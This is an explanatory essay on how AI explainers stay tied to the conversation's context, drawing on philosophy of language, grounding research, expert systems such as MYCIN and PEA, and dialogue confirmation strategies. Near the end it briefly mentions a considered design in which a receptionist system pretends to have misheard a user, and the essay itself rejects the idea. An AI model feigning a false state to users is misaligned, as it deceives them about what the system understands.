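# Contextfulness in explanations: keeping an explanation tied to the dialogue and telling the user when the context changes

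## What a follow-up question leaves unsaid

Contextfulness is a requirement on explainers, the systems or parts of systems that explain an AI model's outputs. It requires them to tie each explanation to a stated context and to tell the user, the person receiving the explanation, when that context changes. Context means whatever fixes the meaning of a question or an answer, such as the case under discussion, the comparison the user has in mind, the constraints in force and the earlier turns. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach named the requirement in 2019–2020. The underlying difficulty also arises in conversations between people, and philosophers and psychologists had described most of its parts by the early 1990s.

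Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40,000. Anyone who earns less must be at least 30 and have no more than one existing loan. The lender refuses a 27-year-old applicant who earns 35,000 and has two loans. The explainer offers a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the output, by saying, "Had your income been 40,000, you would have been approved." The applicant asks, "What if I had only one loan?"

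This question could be about either of two people. One is the real applicant, who earns 35,000. This person would still be refused after dropping a loan, because a 27-year-old fails the age condition however few loans they have. The other is the hypothetical applicant the explainer has just mentioned, who is identical except for an income of 40,000. That person would be approved, as they already were with two loans.

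Suppose the explainer still has the hypothetical applicant in its internal state, the record of the current context from which it computes its answers. The explainer replies "approved", which is correct for that applicant. The real applicant takes the reply to be about their own application and concludes that paying off one loan will be enough. They pay it off, apply again and get a second refusal.

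Either of two small additions would have prevented this. The explainer could have restated the context in its answer, as in "With an income of 40,000 and one loan, approved." Or it could have announced that the context had changed, as in "Answers now concern an applicant who earns 40,000, not your own application."

Restating the context works on any turn and requires no knowledge of what the user has in mind, but it makes every answer longer and leaves the user to spot any mismatch. Announcing a change is harder to overlook and adds words only when something changes, but the explainer can detect changes only in its own record. In the loan example, the record moved to 40,000 with the first explanation, which was the time to announce the change. The applicant's attention then went back to 35,000 while the record stayed at 40,000, so nothing triggered an announcement at the follow-up.

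### Words that lean on earlier turns

People keep follow-up questions short because they count on earlier turns to supply the rest. Linguists call this omission ellipsis. Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Discourse over Discourse*, say that shared context lets speakers leave out the obvious and focus on the rest. A user who asks "What if I had only one loan?" leaves out the applicant's age, income and lender to avoid typing them again.

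Pronouns and phrases like "the cat" depend on context in the same way. The philosopher David Lewis illustrates this with two real cats in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). Bruce is dashing about the room, so "the cat" at first means Bruce. Lewis then talks about Albert, who lives in New Zealand, until "the cat" means Albert. Next he says that the cat is about to pounce on the listener. Albert cannot pounce from New Zealand to Princeton, so "the cat" now means Bruce again, though nobody has mentioned a switch. A later remark that the cat prefers moist food is about Bruce, but it would also make sense about Albert, so a listener who missed the remark about pouncing would think it was about the wrong cat. Lewis grants that such talk is confusing.

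It can also be unclear how long a supposition lasts. Lewis holds that a phrase such as "in view of what is known" stays in force "until further notice", governing later uses of "can" and "must". If "had your income been 40,000" works the same way, the explainer that answered "approved" was following an ordinary rule of conversation.

A human loan officer would probably have guessed better. The applicant has just heard that 40,000 is enough with two loans, so the question about one loan only makes sense if they want to know whether they could get approved at 35,000. But if they had asked, "What if I had three loans?", it would make sense to assume they meant at 40,000, since the lender has already refused them at 35,000 with two. An explainer that always carries its last supposition forward will misread the question about one loan, and one that always returns to the applicant's real income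 will misread the question about three.

### What each side takes for granted

A presupposition is something that a question takes for granted without asserting it. "What if I had only one loan?" presupposes that the applicant has more than one. Stalnaker (1973) observed that people ask questions against a background of knowledge that they share, or at least treat as shared. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) gives a more exact definition, in which a proposition is common ground in a group when all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Acceptance is looser than belief, since people can accept something for the sake of argument. A speaker presupposes whatever they believe the common ground to be, and they can be wrong about it.

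If what each party takes to be common ground is represented by the set of possible situations it leaves open, it follows from the definition that the group's set is the union of its members' sets. A proposition is therefore common ground only if every member takes it to be. In the loan example, the applicant treats the income under discussion as 35,000, while the explainer's record has 40,000. (A program need not have beliefs for the comparison to work, because its record fixes its answers much as a belief would.) The union includes situations with each income, so neither figure is common ground, although the matter looks settled on each side. In Stalnaker's logic, a proposition can also be missing from the common ground without its absence being common ground. He calls a context "defective" when the parties presuppose different things, and notes that they may not notice the defect.

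When one party notices a mistaken assumption, they can correct it in different ways. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob can say "it's a girl", or he can say "She is ten months old" and leave Alice to adjust. The first reply is close to announcing, and the second is close to restating. A bare "ten months" would be just as true, but Alice would go on thinking that the baby was a boy.

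Presuppositions can also enter a conversation without discussion. When somebody says something that requires a presupposition not already in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, provided that nobody objects. Lewis calls this accommodation and contrasts it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not turn them into four. Accommodation usually saves time, but it means that silence counts as consent. In an example from Seals and Shalin, an automated interviewer asks a patient, "Do you still go to therapy now?", and the patient protests that they never went. A plain "no" would also have been true, but anyone reading the interview would have inferred a course of therapy that never took place. Accommodation can also go wrong when a language model is answering. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) found in *Can LLMs Ground when they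 (Don't) Know* that language models have trouble rejecting false presuppositions in users' questions.

*Presupposition without common ground* argues that treating presupposition as a matter of common ground does not fit with deriving presuppositions from general principles of conversation. It proposes instead that an utterance presupposes whatever an interpreter must take the speaker to accept in order to see the speaker as fully cooperative. The loan officer's reasoning about one loan and three loans is of this kind. This account may well be more useful to somebody building an explainer, because it depends on what this user must have in mind to be asking this question. The explainer would still be guessing at what that is, and users sometimes ask idle questions.

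### The comparison inside a why-question

The first explanation in the loan example also answered a question that nobody had spelled out, which was why the lender refused. Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He represents such a question as a triple, *Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩. *P* is the topic, the fact the question is about. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes *P*. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what counts as a reason. Context supplies *X* and *R*, which the person asking rarely mentions.

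If an applicant asks "Why did they refuse me?" and the alternatives are refusal and approval, "because your income was below 40,000" is a good answer. But the applicant might have a sister of 31 who also earns 35,000, has one loan, and was approved. If the question means "me rather than my sister", income can't explain the difference because the two incomes are equal, and the answer lies in age and the number of loans. A different *R* changes the answer more, because the applicant may want to know why the lender has such a rule at all, and no condition within the rule will answer that.

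Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's account had no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation, and that without a restriction almost anything can pass for an explanation. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that "Why *P*?" and "Why *P* rather than *Q*?" should be equivalent when properly understood. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the view that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that context selects. An explainer for a lender can avoid most of these disputes. The lender's rule already limits what may count as a reason, and even if "because your income was below 40,000" is true in every context, it doesn't help someone who wants to know what their sister had that they lacked.

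### Divergence, and why it stays hidden

*A*(*q*, *s*) is the correct answer to question *q* in context *s*. The explainer has internal state *S* and returns *A*(*q*, *S*). The user believes the current context is *U*, so they read the reply as *A*(*q*, *U*). This belief is part of the user's mental model, which is their beliefs about how the system works and what its replies refer to. Divergence means that *S* ≠ *U*.

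Divergence does harm on a question *q* only if *A*(*q*, *S*) ≠ *A*(*q*, *U*). Had the applicant asked, "What if I were 30 and had one loan?", the answer would have been "approved" at either income. In an earlier paper, Stalnaker called such a context "close enough" to being sound, meaning that the differences do not affect anything that comes up. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, similarly counts a divergence as a misunderstanding only once it passes a threshold of materiality. But a divergence that is harmless on one question remains on the next turn, when it may do harm.

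The user will notice if they thought the reply was impossible under *U*, and otherwise they have no reason to. In each row below, the reply is correct for the explainer's case and wrong for the user's.

| Question | Income in the explainer's record | Income the user has in mind | Reply | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What if I had only one loan?" | 40,000 | 35,000 | approved | Plausible: less debt helps |
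| "What if I had only one loan?" | 35,000 | 40,000 | refused | Odd: two loans were fine |
| "What if I had three loans?" | 35,000 | 40,000 | refused | Plausible: too much debt |
| "What if I had three loans?" | 40,000 | 35,000 | approved | Odd: two loans were too many |

The explainer gives odd replies only to questions that hardly anyone would ask. People ask a yes-or-no question when either answer seems possible to them, so they will believe whichever answer they get. If they ask such questions sincerely, a harmful divergence will normally stay hidden. Checking the explainer's replies against the lender's rule would not expose it either, because every reply is correct for the case on record.

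A misreading is easier to notice when the two readings call for different kinds of answer. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, quote a recorded conversation in which one man asks another "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off work. The reply is "only Friday and Monday". If the second man had thought the question was about money, he would have named a sum, and the first would have known at once that something was wrong. In an example from Seals and Shalin (2023), *Expanding the Set of Pragmatic Considerations in Conversational AI*, a user in the United States asks a voice assistant whether there is a heat warning today and gets a news article about a heat wave in the United Kingdom. The user can see from the article what went wrong, but could not have seen it from a plain "yes" computed for the wrong country.

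Stalnaker thought in 1978 that defective contexts, in which people presuppose different things, tend to correct themselves, because discrepancies lead to failures of communication that everyone has a motive to avoid, and conversation gives plenty of clues about what each party presupposes. Peet disagrees in *Defective Contexts*, arguing that many contexts are defective without anyone realising it. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Tyler Burge, Betsy thinks that arthritis can occur in the thigh. Somebody tells her that their only pain is the arthritis in their lower extremities. The speaker has ruled out pain in the thigh, but Betsy has not, and neither has any reason to stop and ask. Peet argues from plausibility and does not count cases, and Stalnaker may still be mostly right about ordinary talk. But his argument depends on the clues, and a one-word reply from an explainer contains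 very few.

### Checking takes work

People look for evidence that they have been understood. Clark and Schaefer objected to earlier models of conversation in which the content of a remark joined the common ground as soon as somebody uttered it. In their counterexample, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think of Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann's and Bob's beliefs about their common ground then diverge, and later remarks build on the misunderstanding. Clark and Schaefer therefore argue that a contribution needs two phases. In this process, called grounding, one person presents an utterance and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

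Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe three common forms of evidence of understanding: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", unbroken attention, and a relevant next turn, such as a suitable answer to a question. A typed exchange with an explainer leaves mostly the last form, which misleads the loan applicant. "Approved" is a suitable answer to the question, so the applicant can reasonably take it as a sign that the explainer is answering about the case they meant.

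When exact agreement matters, people restate what they heard. In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the partner repeats it, and the speaker confirms it. Restating suits book numbers because a wrong digit sounds as plausible as the right one. People do not restate everything, because it is tiresome. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that people try to minimise their joint effort when settling what they are referring to. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort, and it covers all the work that both parties do between the start of a contribution and its mutual acceptance. Older principles required the speaker to be brief and assumed that everything would go smoothly.

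A bare "approved" saves the explainer and the user effort overall only if the user interprets it correctly. But if the explainer restated the context on every turn, an applicant with ten questions would read "with an income of 40,000" ten times and soon stop noticing it. The definition of divergence suggests a middle course. The explainer could compute its answer under each context the user might plausibly have in mind, reply briefly if the answers agree, and restate the context if they differ. For the lender's rule, this takes two evaluations instead of one. After a long conversation, there would be more plausible contexts to check, and differences in context that don't change the current answer would still carry over into later turns.

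Users know what they meant, but they may not check whether the explainer has understood them. Between people, somebody starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research that Abbaschian cites. Abbaschian also cites work by Corti and Gillespie, who found that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. The explainer therefore has to do more of the checking, and it can restate a context or announce a change in it only if it keeps *S* in a form that it can put into words.

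## Expert systems that kept a record of their explanations, 1980s and 1990s

The earliest programs that explained themselves kept a record of their reasoning but not of their explanations. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying if-then rules and asking for any facts it lacked. A doctor could type "Why?" to learn why the program had asked a question, or "How?" to learn how it had reached a conclusion. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, points out that these answers were by-products of how such programs reasoned. The programs worked backward from a goal to the facts that would settle it, so they kept a stack of unsettled goals, which supplied the answer to "Why?". The answer to "How?" came from the proof trace, a list of the program's deductions.

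Gilbert finds several faults in these answers. They followed the layout of the rule base, which often made them hard to understand. They included internal steps such as arithmetic and repeated any deduction the program had made twice. Users got every detail, even if they wanted an overview, and regardless of what they already knew. The trace was also little use for questions like "Why is X not true?", because it recorded only the rules that had fired. Recording the failed rules too would not have solved this, because there are endless reasons why something is not true, and the program had no way to identify which ones the user would find relevant.

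MYCIN took some account of context. If a doctor typed "Why?" again, the program moved one goal up its stack and explained that goal. But it used only its position in its own reasoning and did not use the wording of its last answer, so a doctor puzzled by a claim in that answer could not get it explained by asking "Why?".

### Segments, purposes and a stack of topics

To interpret a second "Why?" as a person would, a program needs some account of how a conversation is organised. *Attention, intentions, and the structure of discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) gives one with three components. The linguistic structure groups utterances into segments. The intentional structure consists of the purposes of those segments and the relations between them. One purpose dominates another if achieving the second helps to achieve the first, and precedes another if the speaker has to achieve it first. The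 attentional state is what the parties are focusing on at each point.

Grosz and Sidner model the attentional state as a stack. When a new segment begins, a focus space containing the things under discussion and the segment's purpose goes on top of the stack (a push). When the segment ends, its space comes off (a pop) and the one below is on top again. A listener who hears "it" or "the cat" looks in the top space first. Speakers can mark these moves with cue words. "Now" often marks a push, and "anyway" usually marks a pop.

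In the loan example, the bottom space contains the real applicant, who earns 35,000. "Had your income been 40,000" pushes a space containing the hypothetical applicant onto the stack. The applicant then asks, "What if I had only one loan?" without a cue word. The applicant has popped the hypothetical space but the explainer has not, so their stacks differ. "Anyway, what if I had only one loan?" would probably have prevented the second refusal. But if the conversation had piled up three suppositions, "anyway" would not make clear how many to drop, and one of the parties would have to name the income.

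*Planning Text about Plans Interactively* describes the Interactive Discourse Planner, a program from the mid-1990s that discussed driving routes and used such a cue word itself. The program distinguished between questions that served the purpose of the conversation, digressions, and incoherent questions, which pointed to a more serious misunderstanding. In one demonstration, it recommended taking Maple to a shopping mall instead of Sheridan, and the listener asked "Why?" three times in a row. The answers drifted from heavy traffic to the number of businesses on each road and then to the age of the route. After the third answer, the program returned to its first reason and marked the return with a cue word, adding, "anyways, taking Maple avoids heavy traffic."

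### A stored plan for every explanation

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, complained that expert systems could not clarify an explanation, elaborate on it or answer a follow-up question in context. They proposed that the program plan each explanation, record the plan, and consult it when the user responded. Their group at the University of Southern California tried this in the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which suggested improvements to Common Lisp programs. A typical suggestion was to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` can store it only in a simple variable, while `setf` can also store it in other places, such as either half of a pair.

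Planning starts with a discourse goal, which is a change the explanation should bring about in the user. When the program recommends a replacement, the goal is for the user to want to make it. The program also turns the user's questions into goals.

The planner then searches a library for strategies that can achieve the goal. Moore and Paris report more than 60 of them in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*. Each strategy lists its effect, the conditions for using it, a main subgoal and sometimes further subgoals, which may be optional. For example, one strategy for persuading a user to do something requires that the action be a step towards a goal the user already has. Its subgoal is to present that goal as a reason for the action.

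The planner rejects a strategy if its conditions about Lisp or the program's own reasoning do not hold. But if a condition is about the user, and the user model (the program's record of the user's knowledge and goals) does not show that it holds, the planner can assume that it does and record the assumption in the plan.

Several strategies usually remain, and the planner scores them. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models*, describe the score of a strategy *o* as a weighted sum:

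score(*o*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *h*ᵢ(*o*)

Each *h*ᵢ measures one of five properties of the strategy on a scale up to 1: how many assumptions it needs, how many familiar concepts it uses, how many of its concepts have already come up in the conversation, how specific its conditions are, and how much text it will produce. A positive weight favours a property and a negative weight counts against it, so a weight of −0.9 on assumptions strongly discourages strategies that rely on guesses about the user.

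In an example from Moore and Paris, the planner has to explain what a generalised variable is, meaning any storage place that `setf` can fill. It can name the broader class that generalised variables belong to, build up from simple variables, or give examples. None of these requires an assumption about the user, so all three score 0 on that property. They use two, four and two familiar concepts respectively, which gives scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The other properties are taken to be equal, so the planner builds up from simple variables.

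The chosen strategy sets subgoals, and the planner finds strategies for those in turn until every remaining subgoal is a single act, such as informing or recommending. A separate program turns these acts into English. The finished text plan is a tree that contains every goal and subgoal, the relations between the parts of the text, the strategies the planner passed over and the assumptions it made. The tree also represents Grosz and Sidner's structures. Higher goals dominate lower ones, left-to-right order gives precedence, and a pointer marks the node in focus. Going up the tree from that node recovers earlier topics, much as going down the stack would.

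### Three readings of a bare "Why?"

In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Cécile Paris follows one conversation. The user wants to make a program easier to maintain, and PEA recommends replacing `(setq x 1)` with `(setf x 1)`. The user asks, "Why?" The question is easy to interpret because PEA has made only one recommendation. The planner adopts the goal of persuading the user and searches the record of how the expert system reached its advice. It finds six goals that the replacement serves, ranging from applying this change to improving the program as a whole. The user is known to have two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain. The planner picks the more specific one to avoid explaining steps the user already understands.

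PEA therefore replies that it is trying to enhance maintainability by applying transformations that enhance maintainability, and that changing `setq` to `setf` is one of them. The user asks "Why?" again, which could now mean at least three things.

| What "Why?" might mean | Part of the last answer it picks up | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why does changing `setq` to `setf` enhance maintainability? | The final statement | `setf` has more general uses |
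| Why apply such transformations to enhance maintainability? | The method | The general principle behind PEA's method |
| Why enhance maintainability at all? | The goal | The user asked for it |

MYCIN would have chosen the last reading, because it always moved up to the next goal. According to Paris, most people would choose the first, since they take "Why?" to be about whatever the other person just said. PEA does the same, because the pointer in its stored plan is at the node for the final statement and its rules for ambiguous questions favour the node in focus. PEA explains that a transformation enhances maintainability if the new command has more general uses than the old one, and that `setf` can assign a value to any generalised variable, while `setq` can assign one only to a simple variable.

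If the user meant one of the other readings, they have a good chance of noticing, because the answer is about the uses of `setf` and not about why anyone would want maintainable code. They can then ask the intended question in full, since "Why are you trying to achieve this goal?" is among the types of question PEA can handle. The applicant in the loan example can't tell which question was answered, because a bare "approved" could answer either reading.

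### Recovering from "Huh?"

Users who don't understand an answer can't always say what is wrong with it, so PEA also accepts "Huh?". Moore and Paris illustrate this with a similar conversation, in which PEA gives a longer answer to the first "Why?" and mentions generalised variables. Nothing in the user model indicates that the user knows this term. PEA would have defined it straight away in verbose mode, but in terse mode it assumes that the user knows it and attaches this assumption to the relevant node of the plan.

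The user types, "Huh?" PEA checks the plan behind its previous answer, finds the assumption and concludes that it was probably mistaken. It then explains generalised variables by building up from simple ones, as in the scoring example. The user types "Huh?" again. The new plan contains no assumption that could account for the confusion, so PEA concludes that its explanation of the concept has failed. A rule for repeated failures favours examples, so from its unused strategies PEA chooses to give examples, and it offers the two halves of a Lisp pair. It picks these because the functions that access them appear in the user's code, which PEA scanned before the conversation.

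The record helps less if the user model wrongly lists a concept as familiar. If the model had listed generalised variables as familiar, PEA would have made no assumption, and the plan would not have shown the source of the trouble. PEA would have tried to replan the entire explanation in another way. If it had no strategies left, it would have shown a menu of the questions it could answer about its explanation, including "What is a generalized variable?" The user would eventually have found the explanation they needed, but would have had to read more.

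"Huh?" is also a poor way to correct a misread question. Suppose the user's second "Why?" had meant "Why enhance maintainability at all?" and the user replied "Huh?" to the system's answer about generalised variables. The recovery procedure Moore and Paris describe looks for a bad assumption about the user's knowledge or goals, or for a discourse goal that failed. It would most likely explain generalised variables to someone who had never asked about them. The stored plan makes it easy for the system to retry the same goal, but the user has to be more explicit if the goal itself was wrong.

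An explainer for loans could keep the same kind of record. Next to "approved" it could store the assumption that the applicant is thinking of an income of 40,000. If the applicant objected, the explainer could check that assumption first.

### Pointing at the text

Moore and Swartout (1990), in *Pointing*, let users avoid some of these ambiguities. They observed that follow-up questions often refer to both the conversation ("what you said about variables") and the subject matter (the variables themselves), which made them very hard for programs of the time to interpret. In their interface, the user highlights part of an explanation, and the program displays a menu of questions someone might ask about that part at that point in the conversation. The user then picks one.

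This only works if the program can identify what the user is pointing at. PEA can trace a highlighted phrase back to a node in the text plan, which shows what the phrase was for and which concepts it involves. A program that printed ready-made text would have only the string of characters. PEA's menu also spells out the questions in full, so a user who would have typed "Why?" can compare the possible meanings and choose the one they meant before PEA answers.

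However, users can only point at text that is displayed. If the explainer answers "approved", the applicant can highlight that word but not the income of 40,000 that the answer leaves out. The menu could include the income in its questions, as in "Why would I be approved with an income of 40,000?", but the explainer would then be restating the context in the menu instead of the answer.

### Reacting instead of predicting

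Much research on explanation in the 1980s aimed to produce the best possible answer on the first attempt, using a detailed model of the user. Moore and Paris doubted that such models would ever be reliable enough. Writing one by hand for each user takes too long and leads to mistakes, and Karen Spärck Jones had questioned whether programs could build them automatically. Moore and Paris argued that a program could work with a poor model if it could respond when an explanation failed.

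Their main evidence came from conversations between people. In one, a student and a teacher discussed how to program a calculator. The teacher suggested representing plus by 1 and minus by 2. The student asked whether plus and minus weren't both 1. The teacher saw that the student was thinking of precedence, the order in which a calculator carries out operations, and replied, "No, that's the precedence." The teacher had not predicted that the two of them would have different things in mind when they talked about numbers for operators, but one odd question revealed it. Clearing it up took longer, and each of the student's responses gave the teacher more to work with. The student answered the correction with little more than "uh", the teacher offered another method, and the student later asked whether to store the operator or its precedence.

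Gilbert defends a similar policy, which he calls "maximum presumption". A speaker talks as if the listener already knows everything needed to understand, and relies on the listener to ask if they don't. The speaker then doesn't have to question the listener about what they know, or even keep track of it. Gilbert thinks people mostly talk this way outside special settings such as teaching.

The argument is convincing for unfamiliar terms, since somebody who has never heard of a generalised variable will know that they don't understand. It is weaker for divergence. The student's question gave the teacher something to react to, but the loan applicant finds "approved" believable and has no reason to ask anything. PEA's user model would not help much either, because it records the user's goals, the concepts and facts they know, and what they know how to do, but not what they think the conversation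 is currently about. PEA's pointer marks the program's own focus, and PEA operates as if the user shared that focus.

Users may also say less to a program than to a person, so a program that waits for feedback may not get much. Gilbert reports that explanations occur throughout conversations between people, but that studies of people using computers found few, even when a hidden person played the computer. He suggests that users may not expect a computer to explain anything well, or that the strangeness of the situation may inhibit them.

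A user's silence is hard to interpret. Moore and Paris suggest that if PEA defines a concept and the user asks nothing further, the program could mark the concept as known. This resembles Lewis's accommodation, in which a presupposition takes hold because nobody objects, and it carries the same risk of mistaking silence for acceptance. Moore and Paris say it would take empirical studies to establish what a program should conclude from users' follow-up behaviour.

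Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which taught people about electrical circuits, asked for feedback more often, pausing after every sentence so that the user could choose a response from a menu. If the user asked about something that came later, EDGE could say "We'll be getting to that in a moment", and if they insisted, it answered, then returned to its lesson. *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes this kind of system as planning on two levels, one for the content and one for the dialogue. EDGE could tell users where they were in the explanation because it had a curriculum to follow. Moore and Paris considered this approach right for teaching but not for giving advice, where the user's questions determine the course of the conversation. They expected a complete system to need both methods.

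### What remained unbuilt and untested

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, insisted that a program cannot treat each question and answer in isolation. They were less sure whether it should ever remove anything from its record of the conversation, and if so, what and when. In the loan example, the question is when "had your income been 40,000" should stop applying. A complete record would show that the explainer had introduced the supposition, but not whether it still applied.

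These systems also took a lot of work to build, because people had to write the domain knowledge, the explanation strategies and the weights by hand. Users had to phrase typed questions in a restricted form of English. Moore and Paris were able to reuse many of their strategies in programs that diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks, and in one that helped doctors prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care. But Paris describes the group's expert systems as "demonstration-size", and these results don't show how well the method would work with a much larger body of knowledge.

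There was even less evidence about users. The published conversations are real program output, so they show that a stored plan can resolve an ambiguous "Why?" and support a second attempt at an explanation. They don't show how often the program interprets users correctly, or whether users understand more afterwards. In 1989 Moore and Paris expected to evaluate their techniques in two expert systems that were due to go into use. Cawsey, reviewing Moore's 1995 book on the work, *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, noted that it didn't discuss evaluation and that there had been limited effort to find out what users needed. She found some details of the text plans ad hoc, and questioned the assumption that human explanations are the right model for a computer's. She admitted that most researchers' work in the field, including her own, had the same weaknesses, and called for studies comparing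 systems that adapt to the user with systems that don't.

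## Showing the system's state: spoken dialogue and cockpit automation, 1990s and 2000s

Expert systems took typed questions, so they had the user's exact words. The telephone systems that gave out train times in the 1990s had to work from a speech recogniser's guess, which was often wrong. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, quote a Dutch caller who asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller repeated the destination, and the system changed it to Utrecht and later to Zutphen. Each question included what the system had recorded, so the caller could always hear it. Researchers studying airliners in the same period found a less obvious problem. Pilots lost track of the machine's state even though it was displayed.

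### Two ways to confirm

A dialogue system can check its information with the user in two main ways. Explicit confirmation is a separate yes-or-no question, such as "You want to go to Boston, correct?" Implicit confirmation includes the information in the next question, as in "When do you want to leave for Boston?" This saves a turn, but the question presupposes Boston, so a caller who wants Austin has to reject that presupposition, name the right city and perhaps also answer the question about time.

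To use the reply, the system needs a record of what is still unsettled. Clark and Schaefer's phases of presentation and acceptance are of limited help because a program can't always determine during a conversation whether a presentation has finished. Traum's *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation* (1994) therefore replaced these phases with seven grounding acts, which a program can track one utterance at a time.

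| Grounding act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Begins a new unit of content | "I want to go to Boston" |
| Continue | Adds related content by the same speaker | "on Friday" |
| Acknowledge | Shows or claims understanding | "OK" |
| Repair | Corrects the content | "No, Austin" |
| Request repair | Signals a failure to understand | "Where to?" |
| Request acknowledgement | Asks the other party to show understanding | "Did you get that?" |
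| Cancel | Abandons the unit | "Never mind" |

The program keeps a state for each unit. After someone initiates a unit, it needs the other party's acknowledgement to become grounded. If the other party requests a repair instead, the unit needs a repair and then an acknowledgement. The "grounded" state is only a best guess, and a repair can still reopen the unit for a while.

Confirmations fit this scheme awkwardly. Traum observes in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that repeating what someone said may work as an acknowledgement if the repetition is correct and as a request for repair if it is wrong. The difference matters when nobody replies, because only a request for repair needs an answer. Restating the context of an explanation is ambiguous in the same way, since a user who doesn't reply may have accepted the context or not read it.

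### When a question is worth asking

Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, treat confirmation as a decision under uncertainty. Asking costs a little now, and not asking risks having to retrace the conversation later. Let *p* be the probability that the system has misunderstood, *L* the extra cost of finding out late, and *c* the cost of the extra turn. If the question always exposes a misunderstanding, asking costs *c* and not asking costs *pL* on average. The system should therefore confirm when

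*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question takes 5 seconds and a misunderstanding takes 60 seconds to sort out later. The system should ask the question when *p*, the probability that it has misunderstood the caller, is above 5/60, or about 8%. If a misunderstanding would make the caller miss a train and lose an hour, the threshold drops to 5/3,600, or about 0.14%.

Users catch only a fraction *d* of errors, however, so the expected loss with a confirmation is *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL*. Suppose an explicit question takes 5 seconds and catches 95% of errors, while an implicit one adds 1 second and catches 60%. Levow, cited by Krahmer and colleagues, found a 16% chance of a recognition error after a correct recognition and a 44% chance after an incorrect one. The table below uses these probabilities, and the other inputs are invented for illustration.

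| Strategy | Expected cost at *p* = 16% | Expected cost at *p* = 44% |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 9.6 seconds | 26.4 seconds |
| Implicit confirmation | 4.8 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Explicit confirmation | 5.5 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

With these figures, implicit confirmation is slightly better while the dialogue is going well, and explicit confirmation is much better after an error. Krahmer and colleagues also recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when problems arise.

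Traum describes a related measure of how useful a grounding act *α* is for some content *μ*:

*U*(*α*, *μ*) = *GC*(*μ*) × [*G*(*μ*, *α*) − *G*(*μ*)] / *C*(*α*)

*GC* is how much the content needs grounding, the bracketed term is how much the act would add to the content's existing grounding, and *C* is the cost of the act. An act scores close to zero if it repeats something both parties have already settled or grounds a detail that will change before anyone uses it.

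Paek and Horvitz built this kind of reasoning into the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desks at Microsoft. It estimated how likely each of a visitor's possible goals was, and also considered whether the visitor was paying attention and had been heard correctly. In one demonstration, a visitor stumbled over a question about getting to building 25. The most likely goal was a shuttle, with directions a close second. The program calculated that it had probably not recognised the words correctly, so it apologised for possibly mishearing and asked whether the visitor wanted directions. It also increased the penalty for asking with each question about the same request, so that it would not keep asking indefinitely.

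*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) shows how a dialogue system's best action changes as errors accumulate. When a user kept correcting a program that controlled presentation slides, confirming its guess had the highest expected utility at first. After the third turn, it was better to step outside the conversation and troubleshoot. These are worked examples, and they don't show that users did better with such a system. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) takes the same general approach, in which a conversational agent estimates its uncertainty about what the user wants before choosing what to do next.

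In a survey of 104 people, respondents preferred a receptionist who asked them to repeat a request over one who asked for more information. Paek and Horvitz therefore considered having the system pretend to have misheard when it had really failed to work out what the user meant. This might annoy people less, but it would be a bad idea for an explainer because it would give them a false picture of the system's state.

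Under this rule, restating the context is strongly justified in the loan example. Reading "with an income of 40,000" takes a second or two, whereas the misunderstanding leads the applicant to pay off a loan for nothing. But *p* is hard to estimate. A speech recogniser produces a confidence score, though not a very reliable one. The loan explainer has every word of the question, and the only uncertainty is which applicant it concerns, so the explainer would have to compare how much sense the question makes for each. The rule also treats *d* as fixed, although *d* will probably fall as users tire of a repeated phrase.

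### How callers responded to mistakes

Krahmer and colleagues studied how people respond when a confirmation is wrong. Twenty people each made six enquiries, three with each of two Dutch train timetable systems. One system mainly used implicit confirmation and the other used only explicit confirmation. The main analysis covered 443 pairs of a confirmation and a reply. Errors appeared in 116 of the 327 explicit confirmations and 29 of the 116 implicit ones, because the system had misheard the caller or made a false assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel that day.

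| Caller's reply | After a wrong explicit confirmation | After a wrong implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3.44 words | 7.12 words |
| Contained "no" or an equivalent | 56.6% | 15.4% |
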